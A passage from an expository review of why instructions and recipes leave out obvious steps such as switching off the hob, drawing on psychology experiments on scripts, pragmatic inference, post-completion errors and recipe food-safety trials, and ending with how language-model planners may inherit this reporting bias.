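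People mention shutoff steps when their job is to describe what happens. Puig and colleagues generated another 5,193 programs automatically and asked annotators to describe each one in words. One published description includes the line "Turn toaster on and then switch it off", and another has someone turn off the television before picking up a coffee pot. These descriptions average 20.5 words for 9.6 steps, which is no wordier than the ones written for a friend. But few people would ask a friend to turn a toaster on and off without making toast, and the annotator probably mentioned switching it off because there was little else to describe. A planner tested on such descriptions may therefore receive instructions that are more explicit about shutoff steps than real requests are.

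### Warnings in manuals

Manuals state many duties that their writers did not trust readers to infer. In *A Corpus Study of Negative Imperatives in Natural Language Instructions*, Keith Vander Linden and Barbara Di Eugenio (1996) compared two wordings for warnings, "don't" and "take care not to". They coded each example for features such as whether the reader might do the action on purpose and whether the reader would already know it was harmful. Writers tended to use "don't" for actions a reader might choose deliberately and "take care not to" for accidental ones.

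The manual for a non-stick pan could include both. "Don't put the pan in the dishwasher" is for an owner who might think the dishwasher is suitable. "Take care not to scratch the coating" is for an owner who already wants to avoid scratches but may be careless with a fork.

People who leave the hob on mostly know it is dangerous and do it by accident, like the owner with the fork. If the same pattern holds for forgotten steps, manual writers are likely to prefer a reminder such as "make sure you turn off the hob" to a plain prohibition. This is an extrapolation, because Vander Linden and Di Eugenio studied warnings against doing something. Their study also can't give a mention rate, because it covers only the warnings that writers included.

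Safety standards require the manuals for some products to include certain instructions. Under IEC 60335-2-6, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for household hobs and ovens, the manual for a hob with a pan detector must tell users to switch off the heating element with its control after use and not to rely on the detector.

So at least one shutoff step has to appear in writing. An induction hob stops heating when the cook lifts the pan, so the cook could reasonably think that the hob is off. The pan detector makes switching off the hob, otherwise a very predictable step, less predictable, so in theory writers should state it. The rule applies only to the manual, so a recipe for pasta cooked on the same hob can still end with "serve".

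### How people word requests to robots

Many robot researchers write their own test instructions, which may differ from what people would say at home. *Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes the usual template, which tells the language model that it is a robot, lists the available skills, gives the goal and asks for a step-by-step plan. Dicke contrasts this with a more natural request to grab a water bottle from the kitchen and bring it over. The example is Dicke's own, not a recorded request. If the bottle is in the fridge, the robot has to work out without being told that it should close the door.

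Some test commands are too simple to involve shutting anything off. In *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning*, Źróbek, Pulli and colleagues (2026) tried their planner on 24 tasks. Sixteen were simple commands that named an object, a position and a target, such as "place the mug next to the plate". Five were broader requests, including preparing breakfast, which in a real kitchen could involve a hob, a tap and a fridge. In this test, the planner could only list the objects on a table, pick them up, place them and release them, so a planner could do well on all 24 tasks without closing or turning off anything.

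Dicke collected prompts for navigation tasks from 226 people who were new to instructing robots through a language model. Dicke concludes that the models could plan simple tasks by themselves, but that people had to do more of the planning and give more detailed guidance on complex ones. Users may therefore need to spell things out when a task is hard. The study doesn't show whether they would ask a robot to turn off the hob, because a navigation task involves finding a safe route and leaves nothing switched on.

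Earlier research that Dicke cites suggests that people often begin with a goal, such as putting a book on a shelf, and add detail through short corrections such as "left!" when the robot goes wrong. New users also tend to expect a robot to fill in missing context as a person would. Someone who watches the robot miss the shelf can correct it immediately, but someone eating pasta in the next room can't see that the hob is still on, so they have no reason to correct the robot or reword the request next time.

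## Experiments on what readers infer from silence

A recipe writer can safely leave out "turn off the hob" only if readers supply that step themselves. Some of the oldest evidence that readers fill such gaps comes from memory tests. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, gave students short stories about routine activities and found that the students later "remembered" actions the stories had never mentioned.

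The stories covered nine routines, such as visiting a health professional or making a hot drink. Each routine had about 20 typical actions and up to three stories, so one student might read about a doctor, a dentist and a chiropractor. Each story was about eight lines long and gave the beginning and end of the activity, plus about six of the actions in between. In the doctor story, John decides to see the doctor and checks in with the receptionist, but the story leaves out his arrival at the surgery.

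In one experiment, 18 students read 18 of these stories, spent 20 minutes on another task and then wrote down each story as exactly as they could. When they had read only one story about a routine, they recalled an average of 3.03 of its stated actions and added 0.80 that were part of the routine but not in the story. These additions made up 19% of everything they wrote. The share was 31% when they had read two stories about the same routine and 28% when they had read three.

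Another 45 students rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had).

| Sentence | One story about the routine | Three stories about the routine |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the story | 5.46 | 5.59 |
| Unstated, but part of the routine | 3.91 | 4.81 |
| False | 1.71 | 1.86 |

With one story, the average for unstated actions was just below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the students were unsure. The average was higher with three stories partly because students also confused one story with another. Someone who had read that Bill arrived at the dentist's might misremember it as John arriving at the doctor's.

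These figures probably understate how much readers assume, because the students had to judge what was in the text, not what happened. A student could be certain that John arrived at the surgery and still remember correctly that the text didn't include his arrival.

The results also leave open when readers fill the gap. They might add each missing action as they read, or they might store only the stated actions and use their general knowledge of the routine when asked about the rest. Bower and colleagues preferred the second explanation because it accounts more easily for the mix-ups between doctor and dentist. If it is right, a reader of the pasta recipe might infer that the hob is off at the end only when asked, and so might not think about the hob while cooking alone.

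Reading times don't settle this either. When 54 students read stories line by line on a screen, they took 2.60 seconds to read a line if the previous line described the action just before it in the routine, and 2.73 seconds if the story had skipped one action. They may have spent the extra time working out what was missing. But when the story skipped two actions, they took 2.68 seconds, which did not differ reliably from either figure, so skipping more actions did not clearly slow them further.

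### Do scripts include closing and tidying?

Bower and colleagues averaged over all the unstated actions, so their figures don't show whether readers supply a closing step as readily as an arrival. Another of their experiments gives a hint. They asked 161 students to list about 20 things that people do in one of five routines, and published every action that at least a quarter of the students in a group listed.

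The lists include some closing and tidying steps. The list for getting up in the morning includes turning off the alarm and making the bed, and the list for attending a lecture includes closing the notebook, although more students listed taking it out. But the morning list also includes taking a shower and making breakfast, but not turning off the water or washing the dishes.

The instructions had made clear that the experimenters wanted the dull details, so the students were not leaving actions out to spare a reader the obvious. Their lists look more like the spoken kitchen narrations in which people mentioned opening things more often than closing them. People may also know that an action is part of a routine and still not list it. Bower and colleagues warn that people who recite a script leave out conventions they follow when they carry it out. They give the example of traditional Japanese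 diners, who would rarely think to mention taking off their shoes before entering a restaurant.

### When someone states the obvious

Readers' reactions when a speaker states what they already assume can also reveal those assumptions. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested this with 24 stories. In one, John often goes to the grocery store near his flat. He comes home with groceries and tells his flatmate Susan about the trip. Susan tells another flatmate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!"

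The readers rated how often John usually pays the cashier when he goes shopping, using a slider from "never" to "always" that the experimenters converted to a 0 to 100 scale. Other readers gave the same rating after reading a version that stopped before Susan spoke. The difference between the two groups shows how her remark affected people's view of John.

Kravtchenko and Demberg chose activities that people nearly always do but could leave out without making the event incoherent. In a preliminary test, most people accepted "John went shopping, but didn't pay the cashier" as coherent. Playing tennis without a racket would have failed that test. Switching off the hob might well have qualified, since a cook can make pasta and leave the hob on.

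They ran the experiment three times, with 700 new participants each time, and changed only the wording of Susan's remark. The table gives average ratings across all 24 stories, with the shopping story as the example.

| Susan's remark | Rating without the remark | Rating with the remark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 | −13.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 | −10.9 |
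| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 | −5.3 |

When Susan mentioned that John had paid, readers concluded that he pays less often than most people do. They probably reasoned that she wouldn't have mentioned the payment if it could be taken for granted. They still believed that Susan talks sensibly, so they became less confident in John's honesty. Kravtchenko and Demberg call this an atypicality inference.

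The effect was modest, since even with the exclamation mark the average rating was 72, well towards the "always" end of the scale. The 13-point fall could mean that nearly everyone became slightly doubtful or that a minority concluded that John shoplifts, and it's impossible to tell which from the averages alone.

Two comparisons make it more likely that redundancy caused the fall. In one version of the story, John is usually broke and often doesn't pay, so Susan's remark is informative. The rating then fell only from 48.0 to 45.7 with the exclamation mark and didn't change with "Oh yeah". In another version, Susan says "He got some apples!", which nobody would have assumed. Readers then rated John as slightly more likely to buy apples in general (42.5 compared with 40.8), so an exclamation mark by itself doesn't make an activity seem rare.

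The two emphatic wordings had similar effects, both significantly stronger than that of the plain sentence. Surprise can't fully explain this, because "Oh yeah, and" doesn't express any. Kravtchenko and Demberg suggest that readers search harder for a reason when the speaker clearly meant to make the point. Without emphasis, "He paid the cashier" might be a stray thought, or the start of a longer story in which the cashier turns out to be an old classmate.

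If recipe readers behave similarly, they should find little suspicious in an ordinary line that says "switch off the hob". The same words in bold type, or after "don't forget", could make them wonder what is different about this dish. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments read a recipe.

The effect also grows with how predictable the activity is. Kravtchenko and Demberg plotted each story's rating with the remark against its rating without it. The slope was 0.76 for the plain wording and 0.64 for the two emphatic ones. A slope of 0.64 means that activities rated 10 points apart without the remark were on average only 6.4 points apart with it. Mentioning an activity lowered its rating if it was among the most habitual and raised it if it was rare. There was no clear point at which an activity became obvious enough to trigger the inference. This fits the speech act formula, in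 which the gain from stating a step shrinks gradually as the step becomes more predictable.

*Semantically underinformative utterances trigger pragmatic inferences* (Kravtchenko and Demberg, 2015) reported an earlier pilot with 200 people that found the same pattern but had a weaker design. The same people rated John before and after the remark. Many began near the top of the scale, so anyone who just felt like changing their answer had more room to go down than up. The later experiment removed that problem by using separate groups.

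### What readers say they concluded

Slider ratings don't show why a reader gave a low number. A reader might mark John down because the story seemed odd. In *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023) therefore asked participants to explain their ratings. Most low ratings did come from people who had drawn the expected conclusion. Occasionally someone seemed to consider that conclusion, reject it and give a high rating anyway, so the ratings alone may slightly undercount how many people notice that the remark is odd.

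Ryzhova and colleagues also gave the participants several tests of individual differences. Participants with stronger reasoning abilities were more likely to draw the inference. When a writer adds an obvious line, some readers will therefore take it at face value.

If the inference takes reasoning, distraction might interfere with it. Ryzhova and Demberg (2020), in *Processing particularized pragmatic inferences under load*, played recorded stories to 382 people, who also had to follow a moving dot with the mouse in half of the trials. In one story, Lisa is at a swimming pool and a friend remarks, "She brought her swimsuit!" Overall, remarks like this lowered the ratings by 6.4 points, and following the dot did not significantly change that drop.

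Ryzhova and Demberg then divided the listeners by how well they had answered simple questions about the stories. Among the 197 who had made at least one mistake, the remark lowered ratings by 10.9 points without the dot and 5.5 with it. The 185 who had made no mistakes showed no such difference. Ryzhova and Demberg conclude that the inference takes mental effort.

That conclusion depends on dividing the listeners into two groups, which they did only after the main comparison had found no effect. When they analyzed everyone together, the dot's effect on the inference did not differ significantly between the groups, so the contrast could be chance. The listeners who answered every question correctly also drew a slightly weaker inference overall, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about stronger reasoners, although that difference was not significant either.

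Effort would matter in a kitchen, where a cook often reads the next line while stirring. A distracted cook might infer less from an unexpected instruction. The experiment measured only reactions to a remark, so it doesn't show whether distraction also weakens the simpler assumption that an unmentioned step takes place.

### Why the plain speech act model misses the effect

The speech act model explains why Susan would normally not mention the payment, but in its basic form it can't explain what readers conclude when she does. The model treats the probability P that a listener would have assumed the payment anyway as fixed. The listener therefore learns from "He paid the cashier" only that John paid this time, and nothing about his reliability, which is what the slider measures.

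Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning*, solve this by making the listener unsure about John's habits. The listener then works out two things together, whether John paid and how often he usually does. Let h be the share of shopping trips on which John pays. After hearing Susan mention the payment, the listener weighs each possible value of h like this:

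P(h | Susan mentions it) ∝ P(Susan mentions it | John paid, h) × h × P(h)

The first term is how likely Susan is to mention that John paid, the middle one is the chance that he pays on any given trip, and the last is what the listener believed about John beforehand.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 90% chance that John pays on 95% of trips, and a 10% chance that he pays on only half of them. With α = 10 and c = 0.3, as before, the speech act formula has Susan mention the payment about 8% of the time if John is reliable and about 98% if he is not. The two weights are then:

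John is reliable: 0.08 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.068

John is unreliable: 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.049

The second number is about 42% of the total, so the chance that John is unreliable rises from 10% to 42%. The listener's average estimate of how often he pays falls from about 90% to 76%. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how one true and harmless remark can damage John's reputation.

This version still can't explain emphasis. "He paid the cashier!" means the same as "He paid the cashier" but takes more effort. The extra effort is equally pointless whether or not John is reliable, so the listener learns nothing about him from which wording Susan chooses. The model therefore lowers John's rating by practically the same amount for both.

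Kravtchenko and Demberg therefore added the possibility that a listener overlooks or forgets a remark. They set the chance that a listener takes the plain sentence for silence at 1 in 100, and the chance for the emphatic ones at 1 in 10,000. If John nearly always pays, an overlooked remark does no harm, because the listener assumes he paid anyway. If he often doesn't pay, a listener who misses the remark may wrongly conclude that he didn't, so Susan has a reason to be emphatic. A listener who hears the emphasis can infer that reason and become more doubtful that John usually pays.

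With this addition the model reproduces the stronger effect of emphasis. However, Kravtchenko and Demberg already knew the result they were trying to explain, and they chose the chances of overlooking a remark by judgement rather than measuring them. They say the outcome doesn't depend much on the exact values. The fit shows that the explanation could work, but it would be stronger evidence if the model also correctly predicted something new. The model does predict what speakers will say, for example that they will hardly ever mention an activity with a 95% chance of happening, but Kravtchenko and Demberg had no data to test these predictions.

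### From "John paid" to "switch off the hob"

These experiments mainly support one of the theories' four predictions, which is that stating a predictable step suggests something unusual. The evidence is good for emphatic remarks and weaker for plain ones.

They provide little evidence about the others. The participants were readers and listeners, so the experiments did not test whether writers mention predictable steps less often. Kravtchenko and Demberg did not compare dangerous activities with harmless ones, so they did not test whether a visible danger makes an obvious line seem natural. They also did not test whether readers refuse to take silence as a request for an unpredictable step. Readers who had heard nothing about apples rated John's habit of buying them at about 41, so they did not assume he had that habit. But their version of the story ended before Susan spoke, so they never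 heard a full account from her that left the apples out.

It is also doubtful whether any of these conclusions is an implicature. Kravtchenko and Demberg deliberately call them inferences, because Susan is talking to her flatmate and the reader moving the slider only overhears her. She may never have intended the conclusion the reader draws about John.

The larger difficulty in applying these experiments to household instructions is that all of the stories describe what somebody did. When John pays for his shopping, the reader only has to form an opinion of him. Bower and colleagues' students filled in John's arrival at the surgery, but they did not have to act on it. A recipe reader has to get from "the hob goes off at the end" to "I have to turn it off". None of these experiments gave anyone an instruction or a request, so they did not test that step.

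The omitted actions in these experiments also differ from cleanup and shutoff steps. Kravtchenko and Demberg describe the activities they chose in their pilot as central to the routine, like entering a restaurant before eating there. Bower and colleagues' stories stated the beginning and end of each routine and left out steps in the middle. Switching off the hob and washing the pot come at or after the end. Readers might infer these steps just as readily, but the experiments don't compare the two kinds of action.

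The shopping story could easily be adapted so that Susan asks John to make some pasta and he serves it with the hob still burning. One group of readers would say whether John had done what Susan asked, and another whether he had been careless. If most readers in both groups said yes, that would favour the standing-duty account. A version in which John leaves the pot unwashed would show whether readers treat cleanup differently.

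Bower and colleagues also asked 30 students to mark the natural parts of ten stories, including one about making coffee. The students agreed closely. In the restaurant story, 16 of the 30 drew a line between enjoying the meal and finishing up to ask for the bill. Researchers could use the same method to find where people think making pasta ends, by giving them a text that runs from boiling the water to putting the pot away and asking them to mark the end point. If most people put it between turning off the hob and washing up, a request for pasta would plausibly include the shutoff step but not the cleanup.

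## Whether people carry out steps that nobody states

A cook who serves pasta with the hob still burning has missed a step the recipe writer expected them to take. The cook may not know that this kind of hob stays hot until someone turns the knob, may not realise that the recipe calls for turning it off at this point, or may know both and forget. Most of the relevant experiments concern forgetting, and they show that people regularly miss steps they have already learned, especially once the main job is done.

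People sometimes reach the main goal of a task and then forget a remaining step, such as taking the original out of the copier, collecting the change from a vending machine or putting the petrol cap back on. Psychologists call this a post-completion error.

### A game that makes people forget

Post-completion errors are persistent but infrequent, so observing them in everyday tasks could take a long time. In 1997, Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair instead studied them with a computer game, which Li, Blandford and colleagues describe in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (2008). The player follows a fixed procedure to destroy enemy ships with a weapon called the Phaser. To fire it, the player has to switch on a component called the Tracker. After destroying the ship, the player must switch the Tracker off again, and many players forget.

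Byrne's laboratory kept using essentially the same method, and *Routine Procedural Isomorphs and Cognitive Control Structures*, by Byrne, Maurier and colleagues, describes the training. Participants went through the task once with a manual, then repeated it until they had done it three times without a mistake. About a week later, they did it again while listening to spoken letters, and whenever they heard a beep, they had to report the last three letters. They gained points for correct steps and lost points for errors, and high scorers earned extra money. Anyone who forgot a step in the second session had therefore done it correctly at least three times before and had a reason to get it right.

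In the 1997 study, Byrne and Bovair also measured each person's working memory capacity, or how much information they could keep in mind at once. People with a high capacity and no letters to remember left the Tracker on about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for people with a low capacity who had to remember letters. In another of their experiments, without the letter task, players made the error on 13 of 140 occasions (9.3%).

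Byrne and Bovair explain that the main goal keeps the other steps in mind. While the ship is still there, the player is thinking about destroying it, and the Tracker is part of that. Once the ship is gone, the goal no longer prompts any action, and a player whose memory is already full of letters can easily forget a remaining step. A cook who has just put the pasta on the plates while listening to a child talk about school is in a similar position.

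People can also make errors at a shutoff step in the middle of a task, after reaching only an intermediate goal. Byrne and colleagues compared the Phaser with a second game, the Transporter, which has the same number of steps, grouped in the same way. In the Transporter game, players turn a scanner on, scan, lock on to a signal and turn the scanner off. In the Phaser game, they connect the power, charge the weapon, stop charging and then press the power button again, apparently to disconnect it. Across 164 participants, errors peaked at this fourth step in both games, although several steps remained. Errors also peaked at other steps, which differed between the games, so shutoff steps were not the only difficult ones. But the fourth step closely resembles shutting the fridge after taking out the cheese, when the cook has what they came for but still has to finish making dinner.

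### Interruptions at the wrong moment

Li and colleagues tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. Their participants ran a simulated doughnut machine on a computer, entering settings such as dough and frosting in a fixed order. They then read a report on the finished doughnuts, dismissed it and clicked a button to clean the machine. Meanwhile, a flashing signal prompted them to collect the next order from another computer. During some orders, the screen switched without warning to 75 seconds of mental arithmetic.

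In the first experiment, participants had to clean the machine after every order. In the second, new participants had to clean it after only one order in three, and a message at the beginning of those orders told them so. The table shows how often participants forgot to clean it.

| Interruption | Cleaning due after every order | Cleaning due after one order in three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 23.5% |
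| Earlier in the task | 8.9% | 17.6% |
| Just before cleaning | 29.8% | 41.2% |

An interruption earlier in the task made no reliable difference. Li and colleagues suggest this is because each step in a practised routine reminds people of the next. Someone interrupted while choosing the frosting can resume the routine, and dismissing the report will later remind them to clean. Someone interrupted after dismissing the report has lost that reminder, and the flashing signal already directs them to the next order. By the same reasoning, a phone call while the onions are frying should do less harm than one just as the cook lifts the pan.

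Interruptions also made people lose their place in the middle of the task. Without interruptions, though, people missed the last step much more often than they made mistakes earlier in the task. In the first experiment, they forgot to clean 8.6% of the time but chose the wrong next stage only 0.6% of the time.

The second experiment better matches duties that apply only on some days, such as closing a valve when the last guest leaves. People forgot more often, and they also cleaned the machine on about one in nine of the occasions when they didn't need to.

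These percentages are probably too high for an ordinary kitchen. The participants had only two or three practice runs, and the doughnut machine cleared its display after each stage, so the screen didn't show their progress. By contrast, a hob gives off heat, and most cooks have turned one off thousands of times. In Matthew Botvinick and Lauren Bylsma's (2005) study of people making coffee, the error rate reached only 4%, even with interruptions timed to cause the most errors.

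### Why the hob is easier to forget than the tap

The psychologist James Reason argued in 2002 that the features of a step can be used to predict whether people will leave it out. He asked 95 people to rate 15 possible omissions in photocopying. They rated leaving the last original in the machine the most common, as he had predicted.

Several features of that step together make it easy to leave the last original in the photocopier. The job looks finished because the last copy has come out, which Li and colleagues, following Reason, call a false completion signal. The person had to remove each earlier page to make room for the next, but nothing forces them to remove the last one. The lid also hides the page, and there is usually something else to do next, such as handing out the copies.

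Nobody seems to have rated kitchen steps in this way, so the entries below are judgements about the pasta recipe.

| Feature | Hob | Tap | Fridge door |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job looks finished | The pasta is soft | The pot is full | The cook has the cheese |
| No later action requires the step | The cook can drain and serve | The cook can carry the pot away | The cook can go back to the pot |
| The step is out of sight | Often, as some electric rings look the same on or off | Rarely, as running water is easy to see and hear | Sometimes, as the door may be behind the cook |
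| Something else is waiting | Soft pasta overcooks quickly | The pot has to go on the hob | The pasta is getting cold |

The three steps differ mainly in how noticeable the omission is. A running tap stays noticeable, while an electric ring on low heat can go unnoticed for an hour. If Reason's features have a cumulative effect in the kitchen, as they seem to at the copier, cooks can be expected to leave the hob on more often than the tap, with the fridge door somewhere in between. The hob is also the most dangerous of the three to forget, though a gas hob may be somewhat easier to remember because lifting the pot exposes the flame.

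Fire statistics provide some evidence that cooks neglect hobs. The National Fire Protection Association in the United States names unattended cooking as the leading cause of home cooking fires. But "unattended" includes a cook who answers the door while oil is heating, and that cook meant to leave the burner on. The statistics also can't show how often people forget to turn off the hob, because most hobs left on never start a fire. They can't show the effect of wording either, unless someone records whether the cook was following a recipe and whether it included a step for turning off the hob.

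### Reminders, rewards and redesign

If the problem is a missing cue, adding one should help. Phillip Chung and Byrne (2008) tested two kinds of visual cue in the Phaser game. A cue that appeared just before the player had to switch off the Tracker eliminated the error, but a static cue that appeared earlier in the task had no reliable effect.

The timing matters for recipes. A cook who reads the whole page before starting sees "switch off the hob" perhaps twenty minutes too early, much like the players with the early cue, while one who returns to the page for each step reads it when it is useful. The comparison is only suggestive, because a written sentence may be easier to remember than a static signal on a screen.

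Feedback and retraining seem to help less. Byrne and Elizabeth Davis (2006) tried praising good performance, reporting poor performance and retraining people. Errors became less frequent over the sessions in every group, but none of these measures clearly reduced them more than practice alone. Changing the game so that players had to do the step before they could finish did eliminate the error. Bank machines have changed in a similar way. Customers used to leave their cards behind after taking the money, and many machines now have them swipe the card instead, so there is nothing to leave behind.

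A recipe writer can apply part of this idea through word order. "Switch off the hob and drain the pasta" puts the shutoff step before the cook has anything to eat, whereas a reminder after "serve" comes when the cook may have stopped reading. Neither wording forces the cook to switch off the hob, so a redesigned appliance such as the induction hob goes further.

### Adding safety lines to recipes

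In *Recipe Modification Improves Food Safety Practices during Cooking of Poultry*, Godwin, Maughan and colleagues (2016) tested whether including food safety instructions in a recipe changes what cooks do. They had 155 people in Manhattan, Kansas, and Nashville, Tennessee, prepare a baked chicken breast and a turkey patty. Some followed recipes with the instructions and others followed recipes without them. The researchers watched whether the cooks washed their hands and used a thermometer.

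Food Processing's *Better food safety — there's a recipe for that* (2016) gives the results as follows.

| Step | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Using a meat thermometer | 25% | 85% |
| Washing hands | 40–50% | 70–80% |

A few extra words had large effects. Out of every 100 cooks, 75 would have skipped the thermometer without the extra words, and 60 of those 75 used it when the instructions included them. For hand washing, taking the middle of each range, 55 would have skipped it, and 30 of those 55 washed their hands when the instructions told them to.

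The low figures without instructions also suggest that writers overestimate their readers. About half the cooks didn't wash their hands after handling raw chicken when they weren't told to, although most adults know they should. The instruction might seem unnecessary to a writer who leaves out whatever readers will do anyway. Maughan, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *Food Handling Behaviors Observed in Consumers When Cooking Poultry and Eggs*, note that earlier research had found many consumers ignoring recommended practices, so these cooks were not unusually careless.

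The two steps probably improved for different reasons. Most people already know to wash their hands, so the handwashing line most likely reminded them or made them feel they ought to bother. Many people may never have thought that a chicken breast needs a thermometer, and they would have learned it from the recipe. Recipes without the thermometer line often give some other test, such as cooking until the juices run clear, so a cook who follows one has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

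The results also show that the formula for when a step is worth stating was wrong to assume that everyone who reads a line obeys it. Here 15% of the cooks still didn't use the thermometer and 20 to 30% still didn't wash their hands. The benefit of a line depends on how many people change what they do. On these figures, the thermometer line prevents about 80% of the omissions and the hand-washing line about 55%. A writer weighing that benefit against the drawbacks of adding the line should use these percentages instead of 100%, but the line is still worth including unless the danger is trivial.

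The same result is less certain at home, or with a hob. Cooks who know that researchers are watching may follow a recipe more faithfully than they would at home. Both groups were observed, so that alone can't explain the difference between them, but it could make the difference larger. Cooks also use the thermometer before serving, while they are still checking the recipe to see whether the food is done. An instruction to turn off the hob comes when dinner is ready and their attention may be on the meal.

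### The guidance that followed

Recipe writers now have standard wording to copy. The Partnership for Food Safety Education, an American organisation, published a *Safe Recipe Style Guide*, and Penn State Extension's *Key food safety instructions for recipes* offers a template with phrases to insert at the appropriate steps. One is "Wash hands after touching", followed by a blank for the food, such as raw poultry or eggs. Putting the phrase at the relevant step is consistent with Chung and Byrne's findings about cues.

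The template is organised around four practices: cleaning, keeping foods separate, cooking and chilling. These concern food safety, so turning off the hob has no obvious place among them. The template includes some cleanup. Penn State Extension suggests washing the thermometer probe with hot, soapy water, but marks that line as optional.

Writers may state a safety step for some items and omit it for others. Melville, Baldwin and colleagues examined British recipe cards, 13 of which involved produce that people would eat raw. Of those cards, 84% mentioned washing fruit and vegetables but only 53% mentioned washing herbs. Under the exclusion rule, a cook could reasonably take an instruction to wash the tomatoes as a sign that the basil doesn't need it. Stating one step can make readers less likely to carry out a similar step that isn't stated.

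### Cooks who can't see the recipe

*Rewriting the Script* (Hwang, Oza and colleagues, 2023) shows in more detail what people do when an instruction is missing. The researchers watched 12 people cook at home from recipes that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa read aloud one step at a time. The cooks chose the recipes themselves, and the researchers asked them to read as little as possible beforehand.

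Five of the 11 cooks whose recordings were usable never heard the last step, because they didn't know there was one. Alexa read each step only when asked, and a cook with a finished dish had little reason to ask for another. No dish suffered, because the missed steps either were easy to infer or hardly mattered. But if the recipes had ended with "switch off the hob", nearly half of these cooks would not have heard it.

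In another session, the written ingredients for an egg biryani included "5 eggs, boiled". Alexa left out the word "boiled", and no later step mentioned boiling. The cook boiled the eggs only because she had seen the list online while shopping. Hwang and colleagues suspect that someone relying on Alexa alone might have cracked them in raw. Knowing how to boil an egg would not have helped, because many dishes use raw eggs and only the recipe could show whether this one did.

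A third omission caused a mistake that the cook couldn't undo. One recipe ended with a note to store the chicken and yogurt sauce separately if saving some for later, but Alexa didn't read it. Everything seemed to be going well until the cook, having poured the sauce over all of the chicken, realized that she had made far more than she needed. She discovered the note only when the researchers gave her a printed copy.

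The same cooks complained about hearing too much. One didn't need to be told to put salmon in an ovenproof pan before baking it, and another would have skipped the suggestions for washing clams and mussels. Others wanted more detail, such as how high to set the heat or whether a pork chop needed the stated time on each side. The cooks asked Alexa 71 questions. Hwang and colleagues give examples about quantities, equipment, techniques and when to preheat the oven, but none about turning something off. The cooks may have known to do it, but they also wouldn't have asked if they had forgotten.

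The study had only twelve participants, mostly graduate students in their twenties, which is too few to estimate any rates. Its examples are more useful because they show that a cook can lack a crucial instruction without noticing that it is missing.

### Not knowing, not inferring and forgetting

These failures look alike from the outside, but *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter by Reason, separates them by where the omission begins. People may overlook the need for an action when they form their plan, forget their intention before the time comes, leave the action out while carrying out the plan, or fail to notice the omission when they check. Reason calls a faulty plan a mistake, and a failure to carry out a good plan correctly a slip or lapse. A junior doctor who doesn't know that patients with kidney disease need an adjusted dose makes a mistake, while a nurse who gives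 a dose late has a lapse.

Repeating a task helps to distinguish mistakes, where people don't know a step is needed, from lapses, where they forget it. Li and colleagues excluded two participants who never cleaned the doughnut machine after an order, because they had probably misunderstood the task. People who clean it nine times out of ten clearly know that they should. In the recipe trial, each cook prepared only two dishes, too few to apply this test with any confidence. Asking the cooks afterwards what they thought they should have done would have separated those who didn't know about the thermometer from those who forgot it.

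The cook making biryani had a different task, which was to work out from the text what that dish required. Such inference matters for boiled eggs, because their treatment varies between recipes. It matters much less for the hob, which has to be turned off whatever the recipe. An experienced cook is therefore most likely to fail by forgetting. A recipe writer may be right that such a reader knows the step, but the reader may still forget it if the phone rings.

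## Tests of what language models learn from text that omits the obvious

Experienced cooks who leave the hob on have usually forgotten to turn it off. A planner built on a language model could leave it on because the model learned from text how often people mention turning it off, rather than how often they do it.

### How an omission in text could reach a plan

During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts it so that what the writer actually wrote becomes more probable. Take the earlier invented figures, in which cooks switch off the hob after 99% of pasta dinners but only 5% of pasta recipes include the line. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the line. The penalty is −ln q for a recipe that includes the line and −ln(1 − q) for one that doesn't, so:

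average penalty = −0.05 ln q − 0.95 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.20, when the model gives the line about switching off the hob a probability q of 0.05. If q were 0.99, matching how often cooks do the step, the average loss would be about 4.4, or 22 times as high. Training therefore moves q towards 0.05, and more recipes of the same kind only bring it closer. If the model then writes 1,000 pasta recipes in the same style, about 50 will include the line.

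A planner could omit shutoff steps more often than the text it learned from. SayCan always takes the highest-scoring skill, so if "done" scored 0.95 and "switch off the hob" scored 0.05 after "put the pasta on a plate", the robot would leave the hob on after every dinner, rather than after 95 in 100.

A person who reads these recipes can allow for the omission. If 990 of 1,000 cooks switch off the hob, including all 50 whose recipe tells them to, then 940 of the 950 whose recipe leaves out the line, or about 99%, also switch it off. The missing line is therefore hardly any evidence that the hob should stay on. But this calculation requires already knowing that 99% of cooks switch off the hob, which nobody could learn from the recipes alone.

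Other kinds of text help to fill the gap. Manuals and fire-safety leaflets tell people to turn off the hob, stories mention a hob that someone left on, and computer code that switches a device on often switches it off again. A model's prediction also depends on the text it has just received. A prompt that lists "switch off the hob" among a robot's allowed actions looks less like a recipe and more like a program. Suppose that programs include the shutoff step 90% of the time, and let w be the weight that the model gives to continuing in the style of a program:

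probability of the step = 0.9w + 0.05(1 − w)

The probability is 47.5% when w is 0.5 and 73% when w is 0.8. The 5% figure is therefore a prediction about faithful imitations of recipes, and a robot's plan could be much better.

After this stage, developers train most models further on requests paired with good responses or on people's ratings of the model's answers. This training could teach a model to close the fridge if the people rating its plans notice when the fridge is left open, but the model could still omit the step if they overlook it, as recipe writers do.

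### Reporting bias in text and in early models

Earlier programs that collected facts from text had the same problem as language models. A program that used word counts to estimate how often events happen would rank murder as more common than breathing. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) examined counts from about a trillion words of web text, in which "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the total for breathing to only 1.9 million.

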